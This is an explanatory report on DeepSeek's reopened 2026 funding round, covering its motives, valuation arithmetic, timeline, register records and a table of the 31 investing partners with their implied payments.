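# DeepSeek's reopened 2026 funding round: investors, terms and valuation

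## DeepSeek before outside money, and how a funding round is priced

In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reopened its second round of outside funding, seeking about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) before the new money. The round closed in October after raising about 105.5 billion yuan. According to press reports, the company is valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) including that money.

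The August terms come from Zhang's (2026) *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*, which relayed a report in the business magazine Caijing. A day later, PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Funding Round to Raise $8 Billion* relayed a Bloomberg story with the same valuation and a sum "close to $8 billion", probably the same target rounded more loosely. The October totals come from Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, published in November.

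### A laboratory on a hedge fund's money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. The company builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and publishes their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) so that anyone can download and run them. Its R1 model shook American technology shares in January 2025. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attribute the surprise to DeepSeek's efficiency, as it had built a leading model with fewer computing resources and under American export restrictions on advanced hardware. DeepSeek also keeps its prices low. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it cut the price of cached input (text the system has already processed) by 90%, according to 虎嗅's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026).

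For three years DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, Liang's quantitative hedge fund, which trades using computer models. 慢放 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* that High-Flyer manages more than 70 billion yuan and returned 56.55% in 2025; 虎嗅 mentions a rumoured annual profit of about 5 billion yuan. Accounts differ on who owned DeepSeek in this period. Fan and Li name High-Flyer, while 慢放 calculates that Liang's direct and indirect holdings totalled about 84% in April 2026. The difference hardly matters for control, because Liang also runs High-Flyer.

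DeepSeek had turned down investors' offers of money. Liang said in 2024 that he had no short-term plans to raise funds and that the company lacked advanced chips, not cash. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly seeks outside funding for the first time* links the refusals to Liang's wish to keep the company free of commercial pressure.

### Why that changed in spring 2026

On 17 April 2026, The Information's *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time* reported that DeepSeek was in talks with outside investors, citing five people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) summarised the terms that day as at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion. DeepSeek did not comment, so the reported reasons for the change come mostly from people around the company.

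Researchers were leaving for larger companies. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article for the venture-capital outlet PEdaily, reports that Luo Fuli went to the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025, Wang Bingxuan to the internet company Tencent at the end of that year, Ruan Chong to the driving-software firm DeepRoute.ai in January 2026, and Guo Daya to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in April. Rivals could offer at least double DeepSeek's pay, according to industry estimates in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026).

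The departures were a small share of the staff. The V4 technical report marks 10 of its nearly 300 authors as departed, a little over 3%, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), the fullest single account of the two rounds. 冯 also considers turnover among core researchers fairly low. But Wang was a core author of DeepSeek's first large model and Guo was a core researcher on R1, and losing two such people can weaken a laboratory of a few hundred.

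DeepSeek's employee options were supposed to keep such people, but they had no market price. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set now, so its value depends on what the share will fetch. No outsider had ever bought a DeepSeek share, so the only price was the company's internal valuation. An unnamed industry insider told Liu that top researchers discount wealth based on such a valuation until an outside institution has paid the same price. The insider thought DeepSeek was acting "too late". 动察Beating gives the same explanation and credits the American broadcaster CNBC with the claim that the departures convinced DeepSeek to raise outside money. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, more cautiously attributes this claim to "some reports".

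DeepSeek also wanted its own data centres, having mostly rented computing power until then. Its job advertisements are firmer evidence of this than the accounts of unnamed insiders. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, wrote about the company's advertisement for data-centre staff on 13 April, four days before the funding news. In June a person involved in the deal told Caijing that DeepSeek had begun building machine rooms, but 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, could not confirm this with the company. By August, DeepSeek's website carried a notice seeking engineers for large-scale data-centre construction, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*.

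The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, attributes the fundraising to a different cause, the April preview of Mythos. Anthropic, the American company that made Mythos, described the model as able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The preview may explain some of the hurry, but not the trouble with staff, because Luo had left five months earlier.

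The size of the round, which grew quickly, is a clue to which motive weighed most. Selling $300 million of a $10 billion company means giving up about 3% of it, which is enough to put an outside price on options but raises far too little to pay for large data centres. By 6 May, Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) put the target at $3 billion to $4 billion, with computing as a stated purpose. The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it from Liang personally. It looks as if the need to retain staff prompted the round and the need for computing determined its size, though no source says so directly.

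Gordon argues that DeepSeek did not really need the money because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. That is plausible at the old scale of spending, but the first round alone came to roughly ten times High-Flyer's rumoured annual profit, and an AI entrepreneur told Liu that Liang could not keep subsidising the company from the fund indefinitely.

### How a round sets a price

Suppose investors agree that a company is worth 100 before they put money in. This is its pre-money valuation. They add 25 in cash, which raises the company's value to 125, its post-money valuation. The new investors own 25 out of 125, or 20%. An owner who held 80% now holds 64%, because the company issued new shares to the investors while the owner's number of shares stayed the same. Investors call this fall in percentage dilution. If the price was fair, the owner's stake is still worth 80, though it carries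 less influence over the company.

The easiest mistake here is to divide the new money by the pre-money figure, which would give the newcomers 25%. Another is to compare a pre-money figure with a post-money one. DeepSeek's valuation was 500 billion yuan pre-money in August and 615.5 billion yuan post-money in October, so most of the difference is the cash that investors paid in.

Liang's own stake is an example of dilution. According to 动察Beating, the company register after the first round listed a new investors' partnership with 8.52% of DeepSeek and a state AI fund with 0.28%, or 8.8% together. Everyone else's percentage therefore fell to 91.2% of what it had been. Liang had directly held 34%, and 91.2% of that is about 31%, which matches the figure in the same account.

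An option pool is equity that a company sets aside for employees, and it also dilutes shareholders. Which shareholders it dilutes depends on when the company creates it. If the invented company sets aside a 10% pool before the investors arrive, and the pre-money valuation stays at 100, the owner's stake drops from 80% to 72%, then to 57.6% after the investment, while the new investors still get 20%. DeepSeek created a new 5% pool around its first round. 动察Beating calculates that the pool was worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper at that round's pre-money valuation of about 350 billion yuan. The round gave the options an outside price, which they had lacked.

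Registered capital is the nominal capital recorded in the Chinese company register. It shows what fraction of the company each shareholder owns, but it doesn't measure what investors paid or indicate the company's valuation. On 27 April 2026, before any outsider had invested, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang subscribed the whole increase. His direct holding rose from 100,000 yuan, or 1%, to 5.1 million yuan, or 34%, which the first round then diluted. After the second round, the registered capital was 19.9 million yuan. The reported post-money valuation is about 31,000 times that amount.

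Most outside investors hold their DeepSeek equity through a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli for the first round and Hangzhou Chengyan for the second, so they do not appear in DeepSeek's shareholder list. The limited partners supply money and share in the gains, while the general partner runs the partnership and casts the votes attached to the partnership's shares, even if its own stake is tiny. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Hangzhou Chengce's stake in Hangzhou Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when 31 new partners joined in November. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce and apparently runs Hangzhou Chengyan through it, and the new partners got no vote in DeepSeek.

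A lock-up is a period in which an investor may not sell. Commercial investors in the first round reportedly accepted a five-year lock-up. A share that its owner cannot sell until 2031 is worth less to most buyers than the same share on a stock exchange, so a valuation from a locked-up private round is not quite comparable to a stock-market value.

### Where the facts come from

DeepSeek has published no account of the second round. Yicai noted on 20 November that the company had not disclosed the amount or other details. In October, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) noted that DeepSeek's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open-source releases and technical reports since the first funding news in April.

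The company register is the best evidence for ownership. It shows that Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, who Hangzhou Chengyan's partners are, and in what proportions they subscribed. It does not show the price, and it is updated late. The first round reportedly closed on 16 June, but when 叶 searched the official register on 18 June, DeepSeek's shareholders had not changed. The new ones appeared in July. Tianyancha, a commercial database that republishes register data, had listed a funding round of about 51 billion yuan on 15 June. An entry like that evidently rests on press reports, so a reader who assumes it comes from the register would mistake a rumour for an official record.

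Listed companies have to announce investments of any size to their shareholders, and some of them put money into funds that then backed DeepSeek. On 22 October the games company Perfect World announced that two such funds, run by the investment firms Monolith and Shixiang, had finished raising 7.52 billion and 3.65 billion yuan. Those totals are reliable, but they don't show how much of either fund went into DeepSeek.

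Everything else, including the valuation, the 105.5 billion yuan and most of the terms, comes from reports that cite unnamed people. Many of these reports repeat one another. Zhang's August article carries Caijing's reporting and the PYMNTS item carries Bloomberg's, so two outlets that agree may share one source. In July, 虎嗅's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) warned that accounts of the first round differed on amounts, investors and stakes, and that investors might not have paid the full sums they pledged.

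Reports differ on DeepSeek's value after that first round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites one source who put it at about 400 billion yuan post-money. Reuters's *China's DeepSeek to Raise Fresh Capital at $74 Billion Valuation* cites two people who put it at about 450 billion. Zhang gives "over CNY350 billion", which is probably the pre-money figure labelled differently. The lower post-money figure fits the reported amounts better, since 350 billion plus the 51 billion raised is 401 billion.

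## What happened between June and November 2026

### The first round

Reports agree much more on what each investor paid in the first round than on DeepSeek's resulting valuation. On 4 June, Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026) put the round at about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the largest outside investors. The Information reported on 16 June that the deal was done. NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) repeated this but warned that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed it. Reuters could not verify the details either, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

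The individual amounts come from a 16 June account by unnamed people familiar with the deal, which appears in 钛媒体's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO*. Liang invested about 20 billion yuan, Tencent about 10 billion, and CATL and its investment arm about 5 billion together. The games company NetEase, the online retailer JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith invested about 3 billion each. Two more investment firms, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang Capital, invested about 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund about 980 million. These amounts add up to 50.98 billion yuan, which some outlets round to 51 billion and others to 50 billion. About 31 billion of the total came from investors other than Liang.

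In September, 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) and the magazine China Newsweek printed the same list almost word for word, so the three reports appear to come from a single account.

Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, has a subsidiary that invested in DeepSeek through a private-equity fund. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that Korrun disclosed on 16 July that the round had raised about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. Korrun presumably got these figures from the fund, but its disclosure is a better check than an unnamed source's account because a listed company answers to its regulator for what it files.

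The other record is the company register, which lists stakes of 8.52% for the investors' partnership and 0.28% for the national AI fund, a ratio of about 30 to 1. This closely matches the reported amounts of 30 billion yuan from the other outsiders through the partnership and 0.98 billion directly from the fund. Liang's reported 20 billion yuan does not fit, because the ratio would be about 51 to 1 if he had invested it through the partnership at the same price. The register therefore supports the outsiders' figures, but the figure for Liang's contribution still comes from unnamed people.

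### A second round within weeks

News of a second round came out on 14 July, four weeks after the first reportedly closed. The table shows how the second round progressed, with sums in yuan unless marked.

| Date (2026) | Sum sought or raised | Valuation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 July | At least 10 billion, up to 50 billion | 480–500 billion pre-money | Early talks | Press reports |
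| 24 July | Unchanged | Unchanged | Paused | Press reports |
| 4–6 August | About 50 billion | About 500 billion pre-money | Reopened, with signing expected in late August | Press reports |
| 27 August–9 September | 50 billion | 500 billion pre-money | Nearly finished | Press reports |
| Early October | About 80 billion | – | Still open | Press reports |
| 22 October | About 100 billion ($15 billion) | – | Complete | Press report |
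| 30 October | 105.5 billion | 615.5 billion post-money | Complete | Press report |
| 17 November | Not shown | Not shown | Registered | Company register |

The July reports on the size of DeepSeek's round differed less than their figures suggest, because Bloomberg's figure was a minimum. Bloomberg's story, carried in Chinese by 金融界 as *DeepSeek被曝最快年底递交A股上市申请，IPO前还要再融100亿* (2026), reported that DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. Its sources added that the final sum could be several times higher if enough investors joined. The same day, *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) put the round at 50 billion. On 15 July, Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted as much as 50 billion at a valuation of about 500 billion. The target therefore probably did not rise fivefold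 during the pause, from 10 billion in July to 50 billion in August.

The valuations were also close. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) gave about $70 billion pre-money. At the exchange rate Reuters used that day, 6.77 yuan to the dollar, 480 billion yuan is $70.9 billion, so the two figures are most likely the same valuation in different currencies.

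One of Jiang's sources said DeepSeek was going back to investors so soon because the first round had admitted only a few selected backers and others still wanted to invest. That fits an investor's account to Caijing, relayed by Zhang, that investors had been ready to put more than 100 billion yuan into the first round, about twice what DeepSeek took. Another of Jiang's sources described the July talks as preliminary and said the valuation could still change.

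DeepSeek was also starting to prepare for a stock-market listing. Reuters' sources said it was considering the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, and one of them said it aimed to file within the year. Investors in the second round were therefore negotiating with a company that might soon go public, a prospect that had not been reported in April.

### The pause in late July

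Bloomberg reported on Friday 24 July that DeepSeek had suspended the round. According to Fan and Li, the company had verbally told some would-be investors that they would no longer be signing agreements in the coming days. It was unclear whether DeepSeek had told everyone involved. The people who described the pause also said that the company might resume the deal later.

Days earlier, a purported transcript of Liang speaking at a meeting had spread on Chinese social media. The speaker discussed AI development's dependence on chips from the American company Nvidia and China's continuing lag behind the United States. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it. Bloomberg's sources said the pause stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration at online reports of comments he had made to investors during the first round. Liang had therefore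 probably said something similar in private, though the transcript may still be inaccurate. There may also have been other reasons for the pause that nobody has reported.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* relays Bloomberg's story without those reservations. It attributes the remarks to Liang outright and reports that he personally told the investors to hold off. Readers of that version would have taken the transcript for genuine.

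The evidence for the pause is stronger than the evidence for the reason behind it. Several investors separately told Caijing that the round began in mid-July and stopped later that month, when some candidates on the waiting list learned that the signing was on hold.

### The August reopening

Caijing reported on 4 August that DeepSeek had resumed the round, seeking 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan, and planned to sign the agreements in late August. The company and its investors wanted to proceed quietly this time, and some institutions had not yet heard about the restart. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the same account. Zhang's article says the restart came "about a month" after the suspension, which contradicts its own dates. Caijing reported the restart only eleven days after Bloomberg reported the pause.

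On 6 August Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was seeking close to $8 billion and that Monolith was in talks to take part. Monolith had reportedly put about 3 billion yuan into the first round. Bloomberg seems to have had its own sources, since Caijing's account does not name Monolith as a likely second-round investor.

Reuters' *DeepSeek resumes funding round seeking $74b valuation*, which summarises the Bloomberg story, gives the valuation as close to 500 billion yuan without saying whether that includes the new money. If 500 billion is the pre-money figure, as Caijing specified, 50 billion yuan buys 9.1% of the company (50/550), compared with 10% if it were the post-money figure.

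None of the August reports said that anyone had paid or signed, but some headlines gave that impression. Despite its title, Dina's (2026) *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* describes DeepSeek as "seeking close to $8bn" and repeats Bloomberg's caution that the size, timing and investor list could all change. In business news, "raises" can refer to anything from the opening of talks to the arrival of the cash. A reader who takes it literally here could record $8 billion raised in August and another $15 billion in October, which would count one round twice and credit DeepSeek with $23 billion.

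### Late, and twice the size

The late-August signing date seems to have slipped. On 27 August several people taking part in the round told Caijing that it was nearly finished, and that DeepSeek was still raising 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek did not reply to the magazine's questions. On 9 September, 智通财经's *新股消息* (2026) gave the same figures and again described the round as nearly finished. By then the brokerage CITIC Securities had begun examining DeepSeek's books for a possible listing, though according to 金融界 the two had not signed the formal agreement that starts the pre-listing process.

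Hangzhou Chengyan, the second round's holding partnership, was set up in August, according to Yicai. At first, its only partners were Liang and his company Hangzhou Chengce, and its registered capital was just 6,000 yuan. The investors' names appeared in it about three months later.

The round then grew, and by early October press reports put the target at about 80 billion yuan. On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, or about 100 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), relaying the story, called this nearly double the initial target. That matches the $8 billion target Bloomberg reported, but the total was slightly more than double the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) Caijing reported. Yicai reported that DeepSeek raised its target twice, to about 100 billion yuan, because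 investors wanted to put in more than the company had expected.

The figures of 105.5 billion yuan raised and a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan date from a 30 October report, cited by 郑, that counted nearly 30 investors. On 19 November, 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) still gave a range of 100 billion to 105.5 billion yuan for the amount raised, citing people familiar with the deal who had spoken to Securities Times and other outlets.

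### What the register added in November

The register change is dated 17 November, according to 钛媒体, and the press reported it two days later. The change recorded Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.265% stake and its 31 new partners. CATL invested through three separate funds, and counting those as one investor leaves 29, which is consistent with October's "nearly 30 investors".

红星资本局 wrote on 19 November that the deal had closed "recently", which could suggest mid-November, but the Journal had reported it complete almost four weeks earlier. When the investors paid is not public.

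The amounts in the register are nominal here too. Hangzhou Chengyan's registered capital rose from 6,000 yuan to about 3.44 billion yuan, and 钛媒体 lists Tencent's contribution as 328.9 million yuan. Tencent reportedly paid about 10 billion yuan, roughly 30 times that amount.

Partners' stakes in Hangzhou Chengyan can help show how much DeepSeek raised. Tencent's subsidiary holds 9.5653% of the partnership, according to STAR Market Daily. If it paid 10 billion yuan for that stake and every partner paid the same price, the partnership took in about 104.5 billion yuan (10 billion divided by 0.095653).

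Two other partners' stakes support this calculation. At the same price, the Monolith fund's 7.1740% would have cost 7.5 billion yuan, and Shixiang's 3.3479% would have cost 3.5 billion. According to Perfect World's October announcement, the two funds totalled 7.52 billion and 3.65 billion, so each could have paid for its stake with little left over. This is good evidence for the upper end of the press range, and it comes partly from a listed company's filing.

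A change in DeepSeek's own registered capital may explain the gap of about 1 billion yuan between the partnership's 104.5 billion and the reported 105.5 billion. IT Home, a technology news site, found that the registered capital had risen from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707, an increase of 3,471,211. Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.265% accounts for about 3,439,000 of this. Someone else must have subscribed the remaining 32,000 or so, which would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan at the price the partners paid.

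The most likely buyer is the national AI fund. It had invested about the same sum directly in the first round, and Caijing reported in August that the fund was considering investing more. This is an inference from the arithmetic and depends on Tencent having paid 10 billion yuan, a figure Zheng takes from another newspaper's report.

Yicai noted on 20 November that DeepSeek had said nothing about the round. The company seems to have stayed silent into early December, and no later filing appears to have followed. Caijing's sources expected DeepSeek to apply for its listing at the end of 2026 at the earliest. The prospectus would probably be the first document in which the company states how much it raised.

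## Who invested, and how they were admitted

The company register lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, many of them under unfamiliar names. Tencent appears as a company called Shanghai Hengxiu, and Monolith as a fund called Tianjin Lisi Xingshen. Reporters traced the names to the companies behind them, and the financial news outlet STAR Market Daily published the fullest list on 19 November. DeepSeek has not confirmed the list, but the identification is fairly reliable. Hangzhou Chengyan has the same general partner as the first round's partnership, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), and most of its partners had already appeared in press reports about the round.

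### What each partner paid

Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its stake, which implies a price of about 104.5 billion for the whole partnership, or about 1.045 billion per percentage point. At that price, the 7.6522% stake held by China Mobile, the state-owned phone carrier, would have cost about 8 billion. The table's figures for all the stakes are calculated this way, assuming that every partner paid the same price.

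| Investor | Registered partner | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan (%) | Implied payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technology and industrial companies* | | *37.7* | *39.4* |
| Tencent (internet) | Shanghai Hengxiu | 9.5653 | 10.0 |
| CATL (batteries) | Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan (4.9198), Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan (4.4410), Fujian Shidai Zeyuan (0.2045) | 9.5653 | 10.0 |
| Meituan (food delivery) | Meituan Longzhu | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
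| vivo (phones) | Vivo Mobile Communication | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| Midea (home appliances) | Midea Investment | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| Luxshare (electronics manufacturing) | Lizhen Precision | 2.7739 | 2.9 |
| NetEase (games) | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | 2.3913 | 2.5 |
| Ctrip (travel booking) | Shanghai Kehui | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| GigaDevice (chips) | GigaDevice | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| Xiaohongshu (social media, known abroad as RedNote) | Xingyin Information Technology | 0.9565 | 1.0 |
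| Geely (cars) | Zhejiang Geely Chantou | 0.9565 | 1.0 |
| *State-linked investors* | | *26.5* | *27.7* |
| China Mobile (phone carrier) | China Mobile Investment Holdings | 7.6522 | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities (brokerage) | CITIC Securities Investment | 7.6522 | 8.0 |
| China Life (insurance) | Qingdao Chengxin Zhida | 4.7826 | 5.0 |
| China Telecom (phone carrier) | China Telecom | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| CICC (investment bank) | CICC Hegang (Hebei) fund (1.4348), CICC Pucheng (0.4783) | 1.9131 | 2.0 |
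| Fund linked to SMIC (chip manufacturing) | Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui | 1.5974 | 1.7 |
| *Venture and private-equity funds* | | *35.8* | *37.5* |
| Monolith | Tianjin Lisi Xingshen | 7.1740 | 7.5 |
| CPE | Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| Loyal Valley Capital | Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| Boyu Capital | Boyu Xiaohe | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| Shixiang Capital | Shixiang Shangshi (Tianjin) | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
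| Stony Creek Capital | Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 | about 3.35 | 3.5 |
| IDG Capital | Tianjin Yuncheng | 3.3236 | 3.5 |
| Gaorong Capital | Tianjin Gaorong Changying | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| Legend Capital | Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| Hengdian Capital | Hengdian Baihui | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| Hongzhuo Capital | Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing | 1.4348 | 1.5 |

STAR Market Daily says only that Stony Creek's share is more than 3.3%. The other 30 partners' shares and the general partner's tiny stake add up to 96.65%, which leaves 3.35% for Stony Creek and no room for a partner that the outlet missed.

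The calculated payments are also close to round sums, which is some evidence for the calculation because investors usually commit round sums. All except IDG's and the SMIC-linked fund's are very close to a multiple of 100 million yuan. If Tencent had paid 9 billion yuan, China Mobile's stake would have cost 7.2 billion, Monolith's 6.75 billion and Boyu's 3.15 billion.

Better evidence comes from The Information, which published many of the amounts on 30 October, nearly three weeks before the press found the register entries. According to 智东西's summary of that report, Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan, Boyu invested 3.5 billion, and IDG invested 6.5 billion over the two rounds, about 3 billion of it in the first. Meituan, vivo, Midea, Luxshare, Ctrip, Geely and Xiaohongshu each invested between 1 billion and 3 billion. The proportions in the register are consistent with all these amounts.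 The Information's unnamed sources evidently had accurate figures for the individual stakes, so their total of 105.5 billion yuan is more credible than anonymously sourced figures usually are.

The Information also reported that the national AI fund invested about another 1 billion yuan in the second round, as the change in DeepSeek's registered capital had suggested. The fund is not one of the 31 partners, apparently because it bought its shares directly again. It was the only outside investor allowed to do so in the first round, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

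The percentages are shares of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent's 9.5653% share therefore brought it about 1.65% of the company in the second round.

The Information attributes CATL's 10 billion jointly to the company and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, according to a summary by the financial outlet 财闻. The register shows three CATL-linked funds, but their names don't indicate how much of the money was Zeng's own.

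### How the list grew after August

Bloomberg's 6 August report on the reopened round named only Monolith as in talks. By the end of the month, China Money Network (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post, reported that Shixiang and CATL were also taking part. DeepSeek was also talking to CPE, Legend Capital, the semiconductor specialist Stony Creek, funds linked to GigaDevice, and state investors from Hefei. All of these investors except those from Hefei later appeared in the register.

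A supposedly final list of investors came out on 13 October. According to 动察Beating, which relayed the list, the newcomers were Stony Creek, the SMIC-linked fund, CPE, Legend Capital and Geely, alongside five returning investors. The press seems to have learned last about the largest newcomers, China Mobile, CITIC Securities and China Life, which were missing from that list and paid about 21 billion yuan in total for their stakes.

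The Information lists one name that is not in the register, the memory-chip maker CXMT, which it groups with CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, without giving an amount. Zhu also chairs GigaDevice, which set up Stony Creek. In the register, GigaDevice invested 1.5 billion yuan and Stony Creek 3.5 billion, which add up to the 5 billion that Stony Creek had reportedly planned to invest. The Information was probably describing these two stakes as Zhu's. CXMT and the Hefei investors may still have put money into Stony Creek's fund, but none of them is a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan under its own name.

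Every outside investor in the first round came back except the online retailer JD.com, which had reportedly put in about 3 billion yuan in June. None of the 31 partners is a known JD.com company, and no news outlet has reported an investment through another investor's fund or a reason for JD.com's absence. NetEase invested 2.5 billion yuan, down from 3 billion in the first round.

Liang apparently put in no money this time. The partnership and the national AI fund together account for the whole increase in DeepSeek's registered capital, and Liang is no longer a direct partner in Hangzhou Chengyan. If so, all 105.5 billion yuan came from outsiders, compared with about 31 billion in the first round. Outside money would have more than tripled, while the total raised roughly doubled from 51 billion.

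Alibaba and ByteDance took no part in either round, which is unsurprising because both have competing models, Qwen and Doubao. The investment firm Hillhouse didn't take part either, although DeepSeek's new chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, used to be a partner at its venture arm.

Technology and industrial companies supplied a smaller share of the money in the second round than in the first, although there were many more of them, from more industries. Tencent, CATL, NetEase and JD.com supplied about 21 billion of the 31 billion yuan that outsiders put into the first round, or 68%. In the second, technology and industrial companies supplied about 38% of the partnership's money, or 53% counting the two phone carriers and the two chip-linked funds. 红星资本局, however, describes the first round as dominated by financial investors and the second as an alliance of industrial companies.

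### How much of the money is the state's

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round and 2% of the first, according to The Information. It reported that China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, and that the national AI fund also invested.

The 27% probably includes the SMIC-linked fund, since The Information describes SMIC as state-owned. Based on the stakes in the register, the five named companies paid 26 billion yuan and the national AI fund paid 1 billion, together 25.6% of the 105.5 billion. Adding the SMIC-linked fund's 1.7 billion raises the share to 27.2%. On the same count, state investors would have supplied about 29.7 billion of the 156.5 billion yuan raised in the two rounds, or 19%, which matches The Information's figure.

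The state investors are of different kinds. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and have customers who might use DeepSeek's models. China Life is an insurer with premiums to invest. Only the national AI fund exists to carry out government policy on AI, and it supplied about 1% of the round. Treating the state investors' entire 27% as government policy money would therefore overstate the government's role, though they all ultimately answer to the state.

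CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's listing while its investment arm holds an 8 billion yuan stake in the company. This gives CITIC a large interest of its own in DeepSeek's listing price.

The count could also be too low, because it is based only on the partners' names. A venture fund may have local governments or state companies among its backers, and nobody has published a full list of backers for all the funds.

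State money has become common in Chinese AI. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, cites a count by the data company PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The May article also named the state's main semiconductor fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first round, but the fund was not on the reported list of investors when the round closed, and the state's share turned out to be 2%. The second round fits the trend toward state investment much better than the first.

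### Why the money is almost all yuan

The partners in Hangzhou Chengyan subscribed in yuan, and all the places mentioned in their names are in mainland China. Chinese and US restrictions make American money especially hard to bring in.

The United States has banned its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025, according to Lazarus. In late April 2026, China's economic planning agency told the AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in funding rounds without explicit government clearance. Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus had alarmed officials in Beijing and reportedly prompted the order.

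Lazarus does not list DeepSeek among the companies that received the instruction. Officials are probably at least as strict with DeepSeek as with StepFun, but that is a guess. Neither measure, as Lazarus describes them, covers investors from Europe, the Gulf or Singapore, and no source explains why those investors are absent from the round. DeepSeek may have had no need to look abroad, since Chinese investors offered far more money than it had asked for.

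Even so, some foreign savers have a small interest in DeepSeek through companies such as Tencent, which trades in Hong Kong and has shareholders from many countries. Part of anything Tencent's stake earns will belong to its foreign shareholders.

### How DeepSeek chose its investors

Unusually for a funding round, investors pursued the company, and some were desperate to take part. During the first round, according to 动察Beating, one investor agreed to pay a go-between 5 million yuan for a meeting with Liang, travelled to Hangzhou three times without seeing him and eventually got the money back. A state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest approached an executive at High-Flyer and was given only a company email address. Brokers on social media offered allocations of doubtful origin for upfront fees of as much as 17%.

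Liang chose the first-round investors himself and approached most of them. Funds without a great reputation had almost no chance if he did not know them. When DeepSeek raised money again, it offered allocations to its earlier backers first, a person close to the deal told STAR Market Daily. The register is consistent with this account. Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang all returned, with stakes that together cost about 18 billion yuan.

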